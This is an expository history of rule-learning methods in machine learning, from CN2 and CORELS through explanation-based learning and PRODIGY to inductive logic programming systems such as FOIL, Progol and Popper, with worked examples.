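Entropy has an advantage over counting correct answers. Suppose one clause accepts examples from four classes in the proportions 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and another accepts examples from two classes in the proportions 0.7 and 0.3. Both are right 70 per cent of the time, but the second has lower entropy, and a single further test might separate its two classes.

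The significance test compares the number of examples of each class that a clause accepts, f_i, with the number expected if it picked examples at random, e_i:

2 · Σ f_i · ln(f_i / e_i)

"Sunny and humidity high" covers three Saturday mornings, all of class N. Three mornings picked at random would include 1.07 of class N on average, so the clause scores 2 × 3 × ln(3/1.07) = 6.2. This passes the threshold for two classes at the 95 per cent level, which is 3.8. "Overcast" covers four mornings, all of class P, but P is the more common class, so the clause scores only 3.5 and fails. If CN2 chooses the most significant clause when several have zero entropy, it begins with the sunny, humid mornings. Among the eleven mornings left, "rain and windy" scores 6.8. The rest are all of class P, so the default covers them, and CN2 produces the same three-item list as before.

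The test does not always work on so small a table. Suppose that row 3 has the wrong label, N, and that CN2 has already dealt with the two real exceptions. Nine mornings remain, and "hot and humidity high" matches only row 3. It scores 2 × ln 9 = 4.4, so at the 95 per cent level CN2 adds a rule for the mistake. The 99 per cent level, which requires 6.6, would exclude this rule, but CN2 would then find no significant clause in the correct table either, and would classify every morning as suitable.

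Part of the trouble is that entropy does not depend on how many examples a clause accepts, so a clause that accepts one example scores as well as a clause that accepts a hundred, all of the same class. A later version of CN2 instead uses the *Laplace estimate*, which for two classes is (correct + 1)/(accepted + 2). A clause that gets three out of three examples right then scores 0.80, and one that gets one out of one right scores 0.67.

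### Lists, unordered rules and trees

Unordered rules are the easiest to read individually, because the meaning of each doesn't depend on the others. However, two rules may classify the same case differently, or no rule may apply. Clark and Niblett's version of AQ then chooses the class with the most training examples among the rules that apply, or the most common class overall if none does. AQ15 estimates probabilities when several rules apply and looks for the closest fit when none does. As Clark and Niblett acknowledged, relying on such calculations detracts from a strictly logical reading of the rules.

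A decision list avoids conflicts between rules by using only the first rule that applies. Each rule therefore depends on those before it. "Otherwise, P", for example, is false of Saturday mornings in general, and to understand the twentieth rule in a list, a reader must remember that the first nineteen did not apply.

In a decision tree, exactly one path applies to each case, and a reader can understand that path without the others. But every case must start with the test at the root, which causes the repetition described earlier. The ten-clause rule needs over a thousand leaves as a tree but only eleven items as a decision list.

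### Rule lists for high-stakes decisions

Interest in short rule lists revived in the 2010s, when courts and hospitals were using predictive models that only the companies that made them could inspect. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin of Duke University argued that explanations added to such models afterwards can misrepresent how they work. She recommended using models that people can read, which she argued are often about as accurate as black boxes when the data is well structured.

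Elaine Angelino, Rudin and colleagues wrote CORELS, a program that searches for the best decision list. It minimises the share of errors plus a fixed penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, adding a rule lowers the total only if it corrects more than one case in a hundred. CORELS calculates the lowest total that any list with a given beginning could reach, and discards that beginning if it has already found a complete list with a lower total. The problem is hard in general, but for a data set of moderate size and a set of short clauses, this method often lets CORELS prove that no better list exists.

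For defendants in Broward County, Florida, it produced a list that predicts arrest within two years:

- if the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest
- otherwise, if aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, predict arrest
- otherwise, if there are more than three previous offences, predict arrest
- otherwise, predict no arrest

The list and COMPAS, a commercial risk score whose formula is secret, were each wrong about a third of the time. A readable list can still be unjust, and this one counts youth and sex against a defendant and predicts arrests, which depend on where the police look as well as on who commits crimes. But defendants can check their own age and record against the list, and a lawyer can dispute a particular line.

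## Learning by explaining a single example

AQ, CN2 and ID3 learn by comparing many examples, but a program that already has a good deal of knowledge about its subject can sometimes learn a useful rule from one. In *explanation-based learning*, the program uses its existing knowledge to prove that the example belongs to the concept, then keeps only the details that the proof used. Gerald DeJong of the University of Illinois, Tom Mitchell and Bernard Silver developed the approach independently in the early 1980s. An earlier method, published in 1972, was a forerunner; the robot planner STRIPS used it to generalise its plans.

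Learning by explaining a single example was further from statistics than any other early method. The program used one example instead of a sample, estimated no probabilities, and justified what it learned with a proof instead of a test on new cases.

### Four inputs

*Explanation-Based Generalization* (Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli, 1986) described a single procedure that covered several earlier programs. The procedure needs four inputs, which the paper illustrated with the problem of deciding when one object is safe to stack on another.

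| Input | Purpose | Stacking example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal concept | defines the concept, but in terms that are hard to check directly | x is safe to stack on y if y is not fragile or x is lighter than y |
| Training example | gives one case that belongs to the concept | a red box on a blue end table; the box has volume 1 and density 0.1 |
| Domain theory | supplies rules and facts for the proof | weight is volume times density; the object with the smaller weight is lighter; an end table weighs 5 by default; 0.1 is less than 5 |
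| Operationality criterion | limits the terms that the learned rule may use | terms that describe examples, such as volume, and easy comparisons, such as "less than" |

The program's task is to turn the definition of the goal concept into one that it can apply quickly. Without the fourth input, the program would have nothing to do, because the original definition would already be a correct answer.

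### From a proof to a rule

The program first proves that the box is safe to stack on the end table:

1. The box has volume 1 and density 0.1, so it weighs 0.1.
2. The other object is an end table, so it weighs 5.
3. Since 0.1 is less than 5, the box is lighter than the table.
4. Since the box is lighter, it is safe to stack on the table.

The proof does not use the objects' colours or owners, which were also in the description, or even the fact that the first object is a box. The program drops all these details.

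It then works backwards through the proof to find the most general conditions under which the same steps would succeed, a process called *goal regression*. Stacking x on y is safe if x is lighter than y. That holds if x weighs w₁, y weighs w₂ and w₁ is less than w₂. The theory gives w₁ as the volume of x times its density, and w₂ as 5 if y is an end table. The result is a rule about objects in general:

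An object x is safe to stack on an end table y if x's volume times its density is less than 5.

Some earlier programs had skipped the backward pass and replaced the constants in the proof with variables. In this example, that could produce a wrong rule. If the numbers in "0.1 is less than 5" became two unrelated variables, the condition would no longer depend on the weight of x, and the rule would allow stacking an object of any weight on an end table.

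Learning by explanation also has an advantage over learning by comparison, because the proof leads directly to the condition on v × d. Mitchell and colleagues pointed out that a program that prefers simple features would have to consider a vast number of irrelevant ones before it tried multiplying volume by density and comparing the product with 5.

### Rules that are too narrow

The learned rule covers only cases that the same proof covers, so it does not apply to sturdy objects other than end tables, although the goal concept does. DeJong and Mooney's *Explanation-Based Learning* (1986), in the same volume of *Machine Learning*, gives the example of an ashtray of unknown density with a default weight of 1. The theory can prove that the ashtray is lighter than the end table, but the learned rule cannot classify it because the rule always calculates weight from volume and density.

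Their own program learned from stories, where this narrowness caused more trouble. In one story, John captures Mary, telephones her rich father, Fred, and exchanges her for $250,000. The program ignores the fact that Mary is wearing blue jeans, because it plays no part in explaining how John gets the money. The telephone call is part of the explanation, since Fred must know that John is holding Mary. A rule that keeps every step of the explanation would therefore cover only kidnappings in which the kidnapper telephones, not those in which he sends a note.

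DeJong and Mooney ended the explanation at a higher level. If the program already has a general plan for a step, such as communicating with someone, the rule can refer to that plan without saying how John carried it out. What counts as a usable description therefore depends on what the program can already do, and changes as it learns. They also doubted that anyone could fix a list of usable terms in advance. For example, "provable" is easy to check for 2 + 2 = 4, but in 1986 nobody could check it for Fermat's last theorem.

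### Chunking in Soar

Soar, a system written by John Laird, Paul Rosenbloom and Allen Newell, forms rules in a similar way while solving problems. When it cannot decide what to do next, it sets up a subgoal. After solving the subgoal, it traces which features of the situation the solution depended on and stores a rule that leads from those features straight to the result, a process called *chunking*. When those features recur, Soar applies the rule instead of solving the subgoal again.

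Ellman's survey *Explanation-Based Learning* (1987) treated chunking as a form of explanation-based learning. DeJong and Mooney distinguished the two, arguing that no domain theory guides Soar's generalisations. The difference seems smaller than they claimed, because the rules Soar uses to solve a subgoal serve much the same purpose as a domain theory. Their point that chunking was the more ambitious proposal was stronger. Soar's developers proposed it as the only learning mechanism a mind needs, and nobody had claimed as much for explanation-based learning.

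### Is anything learned?

The stacking rule follows logically from the domain theory and the goal concept, so one can object that the program already knew it. Mitchell and colleagues agreed that the rule follows logically, but found it somewhat misleading to say that the program already knew it. Someone who has been told the rules of chess knows in principle everything about the game, including the best strategy, but still has a great deal to learn.

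In 1986 Dietterich made the objection precise by defining learning as an increase in knowledge. He later explained, in a review for the *Annual Review of Computer Science*, that under the definition of knowledge he preferred, a program knows a fact if someone has told it the fact or it can infer the fact from what it knows, however long the inference takes. The program can learn only by being told something new or by making an inductive leap to something its knowledge does not imply. Explanation-based learning does neither, so it does not count as learning under this definition.

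Dietterich admitted that, under this definition, a program with the rules of chess would already know the optimal strategy. An alternative is to count as knowledge only what the program has stored or can work out within a fixed time. Learning a shortcut then increases its knowledge, but the definition no longer separates a program that has become faster from one that has discovered a new rule in its data. Dietterich therefore sorted learning programs into three groups: those that only become faster, those that are told new facts, and those that make inductive leaps.

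On this view explanation-based learning is *speed-up learning*. It is still useful, because a program with a time limit may solve problems after learning that it could not solve before. The rules of an explanation-based program are as correct as its theory, so they should be judged by how much time they save, whereas an inductive program's rules should be judged by whether they are correct.

The proof guarantees that a rule is valid, but the program relies on the example to tell which rules will be needed. In principle a program could derive usable rules without any example, but it might then work out every possible design for a cup, including designs nobody has ever made. Mitchell and colleagues valued examples because they direct the program to the cases that occur in practice.

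### The utility problem

The savings turned out to be uncertain. Steven Minton studied them in PRODIGY, a planning program that chooses at each step which goal to pursue and which action to try. PRODIGY learned *control rules*, which select, reject or rank these choices so that the program has fewer to explore. But checking whether each rule applies takes time, even if the rule turns out not to apply.

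Suppose a program makes 1,000 decisions and spends one millisecond at each checking a certain rule. If the rule applies ten times and saves 50 milliseconds each time, it saves half a second of search but takes a full second to check. The rule is correct, but the program would be faster without it. Minton (1988) gave this difficulty its name in *Analyzing the Utility Problem*. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* separates two causes of it: a single rule can be very slow to check, or many rules that are each quick to check can together take a long time.

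Minton's remedy was to replace the operationality criterion with a measure of each rule's *utility*, the average search effort it saves minus the average effort of using it. PRODIGY first simplified each new rule to make it easier to check, then monitored it on further problems and discarded it if the effort of using it exceeded the estimated savings. According to Zito-Wolf's (1991) review of Minton's book on PRODIGY, the system typically kept only about a fifth of its rules.

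Minton tested the program on several hundred problems in three areas: stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms and scheduling jobs in a workshop. The learned rules made PRODIGY two to three times as fast, close to the speedup from handwritten rules. Both the simplification and the monitoring were critical to this result. In two of the three areas, PRODIGY also did better than a program that stored whole sequences of actions for reuse.

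Zito-Wolf called the improvement significant and consistent but had reservations. The number of paths to search grows exponentially with the size of a problem, so rules that remove choices at every step ought to help far more on large problems than on small ones. Minton's figures did not clearly show this. The training problems also started easy and became harder, because PRODIGY learned better rules from simple cases, and an ordinary user might not have problems graded in this way. The monitor could also credit a redundant rule with some of the savings that a better rule would have made by itself, and so discard the wrong one. Samuel's checkers program had a similar problem assigning credit.

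Most of the useful rules came from explaining why a choice had failed or why two goals interfered with each other, and few came from explaining successes. Oren Etzioni, who also worked on PRODIGY, later suggested that this was because explanations of success tend to be recursive, meaning that they repeat the same kind of step, which makes it hard to derive an effective rule from them. The explanations of failures in these three areas were not recursive.

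*Approximating Learned Search Control Knowledge* describes another remedy, a program called ULS that replaces exact rules with approximations and searches for a set of them that works well together. In *COMPOSER*, DeJong and Jonathan Gratch used statistics to choose rules. Logic could establish that a rule was valid, but the rule's value depended on how often the program would use it, and therefore on the distribution of future problems.

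### When the theory is wrong or incomplete

A proof can reach a false conclusion if its premises are wrong. Both 1986 papers discuss another example, originally from Winston's group, in which a cup is any open vessel that is liftable and stable. A light object with a handle is liftable, one with a flat bottom is stable, and one with an upward-pointing hollow is an open vessel. DeJong and Mooney imagined a cup with a suitcase handle across the top, like a small pail. It meets every condition, but the hand holding it gets in the way of drinking. Adding "one can drink from it" to the definition is not enough, because the program must also discover that lifting the object by this handle interferes with drinking from it.

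Checking for every such conflict in advance would take far too long, so they proposed letting the program learn a rule that is too broad and correct it after a failure. The program would trace the failure back to the step in the proof that put the handle there, then narrow that part of the rule. In 1986 they knew of no working program that did this.

Mitchell and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect a sufficient theory for most real tasks, and they described three ways in which a theory can fall short:

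- It may be *incomplete*. No theory of economics can prove that a particular share will double in price within a year.
- It may be *intractable*. The rules of chess determine whether any opening move is good, but the proof would be far too long to find.
- It may be *inconsistent*. The stacking theory gives an end table a weight of 5, but it can also calculate a different weight from the table's volume and density.

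Data can help fill these gaps. Michael Lebowitz's program UNIMEM looked for patterns first and explained them afterwards. It might find in congressional voting records that midwesterners support farm subsidies, then try to explain this from its knowledge of politics. Patterns it could not explain were more likely to be accidents.

Mitchell suggested the opposite order, in which the program first explains each example and then passes the generalised result to candidate elimination. In Quinlan's Saturday morning data, row 9 alone left 16 possible "and" clauses. If a theory could prove that this morning was suitable because it was sunny with normal humidity, only four would remain, as many as rows 9 and 11 left together. The program would learn faster, but it would still need more examples and an inductive bias that no proof supports to choose among those four.

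Smadar Kedar-Cabelli proposed merging the explanations themselves. If one cup is graspable because it has a handle and another because it is conical, the combined description requires a handle or a conical shape. The explanations justify the "or", whereas AQ adds a clause whenever it has examples left to cover.

A program can also learn the theory itself. According to the University of Texas at Austin Artificial Intelligence Lab's *Publications*, the explanation-based work of Raymond Mooney's group led to *theory refinement*, in which a program revises an imperfect set of rules to fit examples. The initial theory no longer has to be correct, but the revised rules need testing on new cases, as the rules learned by any other inductive program do.

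## Learning in first-order logic: from Plotkin to FOIL

An explanation-based program starts with a theory that already implies its example. More often, a program's starting theory is incomplete and doesn't imply the examples, so the program has to find the missing rules. *Inductive logic programming* (ILP) is the study of programs that do this in first-order logic.

### What a list of attributes leaves out

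Ryszard Michalski, who developed AQ, devised a puzzle about ten trains, five heading east and five heading west. The trains have different numbers of cars, which may be long or short, open or closed, and some cars carry more than one load. One rule that works is that a train is eastbound if it has a short, closed car.

In a table like Quinlan's, every train would need the same attributes, such as "length of car 1" and "roof of car 1". The rule would become "car 1 is short and closed, or car 2 is short and closed", and so on. It could not handle trains with more cars than the table allows. The program would also have to learn each part of this rule separately. If the short, closed cars in its examples were always second in line, it would have no evidence about a third car.

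Quinlan (1990), in *Learning Logical Definitions from Relations*, gave a worse case. Take networks of at most ten nodes, each linked to at most three others, so that thirty attributes can describe any of them. To express "two nodes are linked to each other", one needs a separate clause for each of the 45 pairs of nodes, with six tests in each. With relations, one line is enough for networks of any size:

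linked-to-each-other(X, Y) if linked-to(X, Y) and linked-to(Y, X)

The drawback is that checking whether a description fits takes a lot of computation. A program can check attributes by looking up a few values, but to check relations it has to find things that can stand for the variables, and a description with three variables can match a ten-part object in up to 1,000 ways. Dietterich, who worked on Michalski's trains as a master's student, told Mitchell that these calculations were very demanding and still are. In an early comparison of learning algorithms, he worked through several by hand and counted how many of these matches each one needed.

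### Horn clauses and the ILP task

Most ILP programs write their rules as *Horn clauses*. A Horn clause has one conclusion and any number of conditions joined by "and":

grandparent(X, Z) if parent(X, Y) and parent(Y, Z)

A variable that appears only in the conditions means "some", so X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y who is a parent of Z. A fact such as parent(Ann, Bob) is a Horn clause without conditions. The programming language Prolog runs Horn clauses as programs, so a system that learns Horn clauses also learns programs.

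*Background knowledge* is whatever facts and rules the program has at the start. A hypothesis *covers* an example if the example follows logically from the hypothesis and the background together. With B for the background, the task is to find a set of clauses H such that:

- B and H together entail every positive example;
- B and H together entail none of the negative examples.

Suppose the background knowledge describes a small family. Ann is the parent of Bob and Cara, Bob is the parent of Dora and Eli, and Ann, Cara and Dora are female. The positive examples are daughter(Cara, Ann) and daughter(Dora, Bob), and the negative example is daughter(Eli, Bob). The clause "daughter(X, Y) if parent(Y, X)" covers all three examples, so it is too general. Adding the condition female(X) excludes the negative example and still covers both positive ones.

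### Plotkin's least general generalisation

In 1970 Gordon Plotkin, at the University of Edinburgh, worked out how to go from two examples to the narrowest description that covers both. Candidate elimination makes the same move when it widens its boundary S. Plotkin called the result the *least general generalisation*. For two statements about the same relation, the method is:

1. Compare the statements position by position.
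2. If the two entries are the same, keep the entry.
3. If they differ, replace them with a variable, and use the same variable wherever the same pair turns up again.

To generalise two clauses, one does this for the conclusions, then for every pair of conditions that use the same relation, taking one from each clause. UNSW's *Inductive Logic Programming*, a set of lecture slides, gives an example about heating iron:

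melted(bit1) if bit-of-iron(bit1) and heated(bit1, 419)

melted(bit2) if bit-of-iron(bit2) and heated(bit2, 419)

The pair "bit1, bit2" becomes X each time, and 419 stays because it is the same in both clauses:

melted(X) if bit-of-iron(X) and heated(X, 419)

(The logic is sound, but the chemistry is not. Iron melts at about 1,538 °C, and 419 °C is the melting point of zinc.)

Plotkin's thesis, *Automatic methods of inductive inference*, proves that any two clauses have a least general generalisation and that a program can always compute it, as long as there is no background knowledge. When there is background knowledge, the obvious approach is to give each example all the known facts as conditions, because any of them might be relevant, but this makes the clauses grow. In the family above there are four parent facts and three female facts, so each of the two daughter examples becomes a clause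 with seven conditions. Generalising the two clauses pairs every parent condition in one with every parent condition in the other, and does the same for the female conditions, which gives 4 × 4 + 3 × 3 = 25 conditions. A third example would raise the number to 4³ + 3³ = 91.

The two useful conditions, parent(Y, X) and female(X), are among the 25. Some of the others repeat background facts, such as parent(Ann, Bob), and many are weaker versions of other conditions in the clause. A program has to find and delete these redundant conditions, and each deletion involves the same slow matching as before.

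Plotkin also wanted to find the simplest set of generalisations that explains the examples, but he proved that no algorithm can do this in general. He found some solvable cases, and for one of them he wrote a program that found definitions in noughts and crosses and in family relationships. His positive results extended to some simple kinds of background knowledge, but not much further.

Twenty years later Stephen Muggleton, a former doctoral student of Donald Michie, and Cao Feng made the method practical in their program GOLEM. They limited the growth by allowing a new variable in a condition only if the earlier variables determine its value. "The mother of X" is allowed, because X has only one mother, but "a child of X" is not.

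### Gold's standard of success

Plotkin's method produces a generalisation, but it doesn't show whether a learner that keeps receiving examples will ever reach the right one. E. Mark Gold had studied this question for languages in 1967. His setting, as summarised in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, specifies a class of possible languages and a way of presenting information about the unknown one. The learner makes a guess after each example. It *identifies the language in the limit* if, after some finite number of examples, its guess is correct and never changes again. Unlike candidate elimination, it need not be able to detect when it has finished.

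Positive examples alone are often not enough. Suppose the unknown set is either a finite set of whole numbers or all the whole numbers. A teacher shows the number 1 again and again until the learner guesses {1}, then shows 2 until the learner guesses {1, 2}, and so on. The learner must eventually make each of these guesses, or it would fail on that finite set. But if the teacher continues forever, the examples include every whole number, and the learner never settles on a guess.

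Negative examples remove this difficulty. If the learner can list all the hypotheses and check each one against the examples, it can guess the first on the list that fits every example so far. Every wrong hypothesis ahead of the right one will eventually contradict an example. Gold's standard does not involve probability and sets no limit on time or the number of examples, so a method can meet it and still be useless in practice.

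### Shapiro's search for the faulty clause

Ehud Shapiro (1981), in *An Algorithm That Infers Theories from Facts*, described a more directed method that still identifies theories in the limit. (He is not the Shapiro who worked on structured induction.) He based it on Karl Popper's account of science as a series of conjectures and refutations. His Model Inference System, or MIS, revises a set of Horn clauses as it receives facts marked true or false. If it cannot prove a true fact, its theory is too weak and it adds a clause. If it can prove a false one, at least one clause is wrong, and it finds the culprit by tracing the proof backwards:

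1. Take the false conclusion and the clause that produced it.
2. Ask the user whether each condition of that clause, as used in the proof, is true.
3. If one is false, go back to step 1 with that condition as the false conclusion.
4. If all the conditions are true, the clause leads from truths to a falsehood, so remove it.

For example, suppose MIS has the correct clause for "grandparent" and the incorrect clause "parent(X, Y) if older(X, Y)". Ann is older than Bob, and Bob is older than his sister Cara. MIS proves that Ann is Cara's grandparent, and the user rejects this. The proof relied on parent(Ann, Bob), which is true, and parent(Bob, Cara), which is false. MIS derived parent(Bob, Cara) from the incorrect clause, whose condition, older(Bob, Cara), is true. MIS therefore removes that clause and keeps the one for "grandparent".

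Samuel never found a precise way to decide which move lost a game of checkers. MIS can identify exactly which clause is wrong because a proof records every clause it uses and a user can answer questions.

MIS replaces a discarded clause with slightly narrower versions called *refinements*, which it makes by adding a condition, merging two variables or putting a more specific term in place of a variable. In this way it can learn addition. Van der Laag and Nienhuys-Cheng, in *Subsumption and Refinement in Model Inference*, give the result, in which s(y) stands for the number after y:

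plus(x, 0, x)

plus(x, s(y), s(z)) if plus(x, y, z)

Shapiro's most general set of refinement steps skipped clauses with redundant conditions to avoid wasted effort. He claimed that the steps could still reach every clause that had no redundant conditions, but van der Laag and Nienhuys-Cheng found one that the steps cannot reach. It describes two things linked in both directions and three others linked in a ring. If the search starts with the pair, it must build a chain of two links before it can close the ring. Going back and forth between the pair already satisfies that chain, so the search skips it as redundant and never completes the ring. The same problem arises if the search builds the ring first. Van der Laag and Nienhuys-Cheng repaired the method by letting it restore redundant conditions when it needs them.

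### CIGOL and the invention of new relations

Muggleton and Wray Buntine took another approach, *inverse resolution*, in their 1988 system CIGOL ("logic" spelt backwards). *Resolution* is the rule of deduction that derives "A" from "A if B" and "B". Inverse resolution starts with the conclusion and one premise, and works out what the other premise could have been.

In the family above, daughter(Dora, Bob) is an example and parent(Bob, Dora) is a known fact. The premise "daughter(Dora, Bob) if parent(Bob, Dora)" would connect them, and replacing the names with variables gives "daughter(X, Y) if parent(Y, X)". A further inverse step, with the fact female(Dora), adds the missing condition female(X). Inverse deduction has many possible results here, whereas deduction has one, because the program can choose which facts to use and which names to replace. CIGOL therefore prompted a person to confirm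 its generalisations.

Inverse resolution can also introduce a relation that nobody supplied. Suppose the program has two clauses:

grandfather(X, Z) if father(X, Y) and father(Y, Z)

grandfather(X, Z) if father(X, Y) and mother(Y, Z)

They differ only in the last condition. The program can replace both with three simpler clauses that use a new relation, q:

grandfather(X, Z) if father(X, Y) and q(Y, Z)

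q(Y, Z) if father(Y, Z)

q(Y, Z) if mother(Y, Z)

A person would recognise q as "parent". In 1959 Samuel wanted a program that makes its own terms. This method is a modest version of that, because it can only introduce a relation that it can define from the ones it already has.

In 1991 Muggleton gave the field the name inductive logic programming, in an article that called for sound principles from both logic and statistics.

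### FOIL

Quinlan's FOIL, published in 1990, closes the period. It builds rules by covering, as AQ does, and it borrows its search measure from ID3. MIS and CIGOL rely on a person's answers, but FOIL uses only lists of facts. Each relation is a list of *tuples*, the ordered groups of things for which it is true, and one of the relations is the target. The outer loop is:

1. Mark the tuples in the target relation as positive and the others as negative.
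2. Find a clause that covers some of the positive tuples and none of the negative ones.
3. Remove the positive tuples that it covers. If any are left, return to step 2.

The inner loop builds the clause:

1. Start with the conclusion and no conditions, so that the clause covers everything.
2. Score every possible condition. A condition is a relation or its negation, applied to old or new variables, at least one of them old. (It can also state that two variables are equal or unequal.)
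3. Add the condition with the highest score and drop the tuples that do not satisfy it. If it brings in a new variable, extend each remaining tuple with every value that fits, so that one tuple may become several.
4. If any negative tuples remain, return to step 2.

Let Tᵢ be the collection of tuples before FOIL adds the condition L, with Tᵢ⁺ positive and Tᵢ⁻ negative members, and let Tᵢ₊₁ be the collection afterwards. The information needed to signal that a member of Tᵢ is positive is:

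I(Tᵢ) = −log₂(Tᵢ⁺ / (Tᵢ⁺ + Tᵢ⁻))

The score of the condition is:

Gain(L) = Tᵢ⁺⁺ × (I(Tᵢ) − I(Tᵢ₊₁))

Here Tᵢ⁺⁺ is the number of positive tuples in Tᵢ that satisfy L, with each counted once even if a new variable extends it into several tuples. ID3's information gain takes both classes into account, but FOIL's measure concerns only the positive tuples, because a clause has to describe only those. A condition scores well if it keeps many positive tuples and makes them a larger share of the resulting set.

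### Learning "can reach"

Quinlan illustrated the program with a network of nine nodes, numbered 0 to 8, and ten one-way links:

| From node | Links to |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 3 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 and 4 |
| 4 | 5 and 6 |
| 6 | 8 |
| 7 | 6 and 8 |
| 2, 5 and 8 | none |

The target, can-reach(X, Y), is true when a path of links leads from X to Y. Of the 81 possible pairs, 19 are positive and 62 negative. The table shows the main choices.

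| Stage | Condition | Positive tuples kept, T⁺⁺ | Positive and negative tuples afterwards | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause 1, from 19 and 62 | linked-to(X, Y) | 10 | 10 and 0 | 20.9 |
| | linked-to(X, Z) | 19 | 36 and 54 | 14.6 |
| Clause 2, from 9 and 62 | linked-to(X, Z) | 9 | 18 and 54 | 8.8 |
| Clause 2 continued, from 18 and 54 | can-reach(Z, Y) | 10 | 10 and 0 | 20.0 |
| | linked-to(Z, Y) | 6 | 6 and 0 | 12.0 |

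Adding linked-to(X, Y) to clause 1 leaves only positive pairs, so the clause is complete. It covers the ten pairs with a direct link, and FOIL removes them.

Nine positive pairs remain, such as (0, 2). The condition linked-to(X, Z) introduces a new variable, a node one link away from X. Node 0 has links to 1 and 3, so (0, 2) becomes two triples, (0, 2, 1) and (0, 2, 3). The nine pairs become 18 triples. There are still 54 negative triples, so FOIL needs another condition. Both candidates in the table would remove every negative triple, but can-reach(Z, Y) keeps more positive ones. It scores 10 × (2 − 0) = 20. All nine remaining pairs are now covered, and the definition is complete:

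can-reach(X, Y) if linked-to(X, Y)

can-reach(X, Y) if linked-to(X, Z) and can-reach(Z, Y)

These clauses define "can reach" for any network, although FOIL learned them from only one. The second clause is *recursive*, meaning it uses the relation it defines.

A badly written recursive clause could call itself forever. FOIL therefore accepts a recursive condition only if some ordering guarantees that each call makes progress. Such an ordering exists here because the network has no loops, so every link leads forwards. If one link had closed a loop, there would be no such ordering and FOIL would not have considered the recursive condition, even though the definition would still be true.

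### Quinlan's tests

Quinlan ran FOIL on six tasks from other researchers' work. On Michalski's trains, it took 0.2 seconds to find the rule about a short, closed car. For westbound trains, it found a clause that covered only three of the five. Michalski's program INDUCE covered all five because it could create a new attribute, the number of cars.

Only two of the six tasks had unseen test cases. One used a set of family relationships that Geoffrey Hinton had used for a neural network. FOIL learned from 100 of 104 questions, such as "who are Colin's aunts?", and answered the other four. An answer counted as correct only if it was right about all 24 people in the two families. FOIL got 78 of 80 right over twenty trials. Hinton's network got 7 of 8 over two trials, too few for a firm comparison.

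The chess task was to recognise illegal positions with two kings and a rook. About a third of the positions were illegal, so a program that labelled every position legal would be correct about 66 per cent of the time.

| Program | Training positions | Accuracy on unseen positions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIGOL | 100 | 77.2% | 21.5 hours |
| FOIL | 100 | 92.5% | 1.5 seconds |
| FOIL | 1,000 | 99.4% | 20.8 seconds |

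The programs ran on different computers, but this cannot account for such a large gap in running time. FOIL can also accept an imperfect clause. It stops adding conditions when the clause would take more bits to write down than a list of the positive tuples it covers, and it keeps the unfinished clause if at least 85 per cent of the tuples it covers are positive. According to Quinlan, no other program for learning first-order rules had dealt with inexact clauses.

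### Where FOIL fails

FOIL is greedy, like ID3, though it deletes unnecessary conditions once a clause is complete. Quinlan constructed a small task in which three conditions have the same gain but only one leads to a definition. FOIL cannot distinguish them, and it fails if it chooses the wrong one.

Some conditions that a rule needs have no gain by themselves. "Train T has a car C" is true of every train, so it doesn't help separate east from west until the next condition describes the car. ID3 fails on exclusive-or for a similar reason. FOIL gives a very small credit to any condition that introduces a new variable, so it can add one when no other condition helps. This makes it possible to find rules that need these conditions, but the credit doesn't depend on whether the new variable is useful.

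FOIL also cannot learn from positive examples alone. It usually gets negative examples by making the *closed-world assumption*, that anything not listed as true is false. This is safe when the data completely describe a small network, but in a medical database a missing entry may only mean that nobody did the test.

Good negative examples also matter. From Winston's two arches and two near misses, FOIL learned that an arch is a block supported by the left of two uprights that do not touch. It did not require the right upright to support anything, because none of the examples made that necessary.

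A more telling difference is that FOIL needs much more data than the earlier programs. To learn how to join two lists, it used 10,261 tuples and took 188 seconds. MIS had done it with 34 facts in 11 seconds, on an older computer. MIS could ask questions, and its facts were chosen to be informative. FOIL has to rely on counts, and Quinlan called its gain measure "essentially a statistical measure". With few tuples, it cannot distinguish a real clue from chance variation. The last major program of the period expressed its results in first-order logic, but it depended on sample size much as a statistical method does.

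Quinlan and Cameron-Jones (1993) later tried FOIL on a series of exercises from a Prolog textbook. It handled many of them reasonably well, but the experiment also exposed weaknesses.

### Drugs and mutagens

Chemistry suited ILP better than textbook programs did, because a molecule is a set of atoms with bonds between them. In 1992 Ross King, Muggleton and colleagues used GOLEM to predict how strongly variants of the antibiotic trimethoprim block an enzyme that bacteria need. The rules GOLEM learned from 44 compounds were more accurate than the standard linear regression, both on those compounds and on 11 new ones, though 11 is a small test. The rules described chemical properties such as polarity and flexibility, and they agreed with X-ray studies of how the drug fits the enzyme.

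Muggleton's next program, Progol (1995), starts from a single example, as AQ does from its seed. It constructs the most specific clause that would explain the example, given the background, then searches more general versions of it. King, Muggleton and colleagues applied Progol in 1996 to 230 nitro compounds, some of which cause mutations. Earlier researchers had divided these into 188 that suited regression and 42 that did not.

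On the 188 compounds, Progol was about as accurate as the best regression and neural-network models, even though it used only the atoms and bonds and those models relied on variables that an expert had devised for the task. On the 42 compounds, it was significantly more accurate than regression or backpropagation, but that comparison favours Progol because these compounds had been grouped separately for being unsuited to regression. The result for the 188 is better evidence because it shows that a relational description could replace an expert's work in choosing attributes.

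### ILP in the 2020s

After these successes, most ILP researchers turned to finding patterns in scientific data and gave up on learning whole programs. Aleph, a 2001 descendant of Progol, was still among the most widely used systems in 2022. Interest in learning programs revived in the 2010s with Metagol, which can invent relations and learn recursive rules from a handful of examples.

Popper, which Andrew Cropper and Rolf Morel introduced in 2021, is one of the leading current systems. As its name suggests, it learns from refutations, like Shapiro's MIS, but it doesn't need a person to answer questions. It repeats three steps:

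1. Generate a set of clauses that satisfies all the constraints so far.
2. Test it on the examples.
3. If it covers a negative example, rule out everything more general. If it misses a positive one, rule out everything more specific.

For instance, when "daughter(X, Y) if parent(Y, X)" covers Eli, Popper discards that clause and every more general hypothesis. The ordering that Mitchell used for version spaces lets one failure eliminate many candidates. Popper starts with the smallest hypotheses, so it avoids FOIL's greedy mistakes, but the number of candidates still grows very quickly with rule size. Later versions tolerate noise by balancing the length of a hypothesis against its errors.

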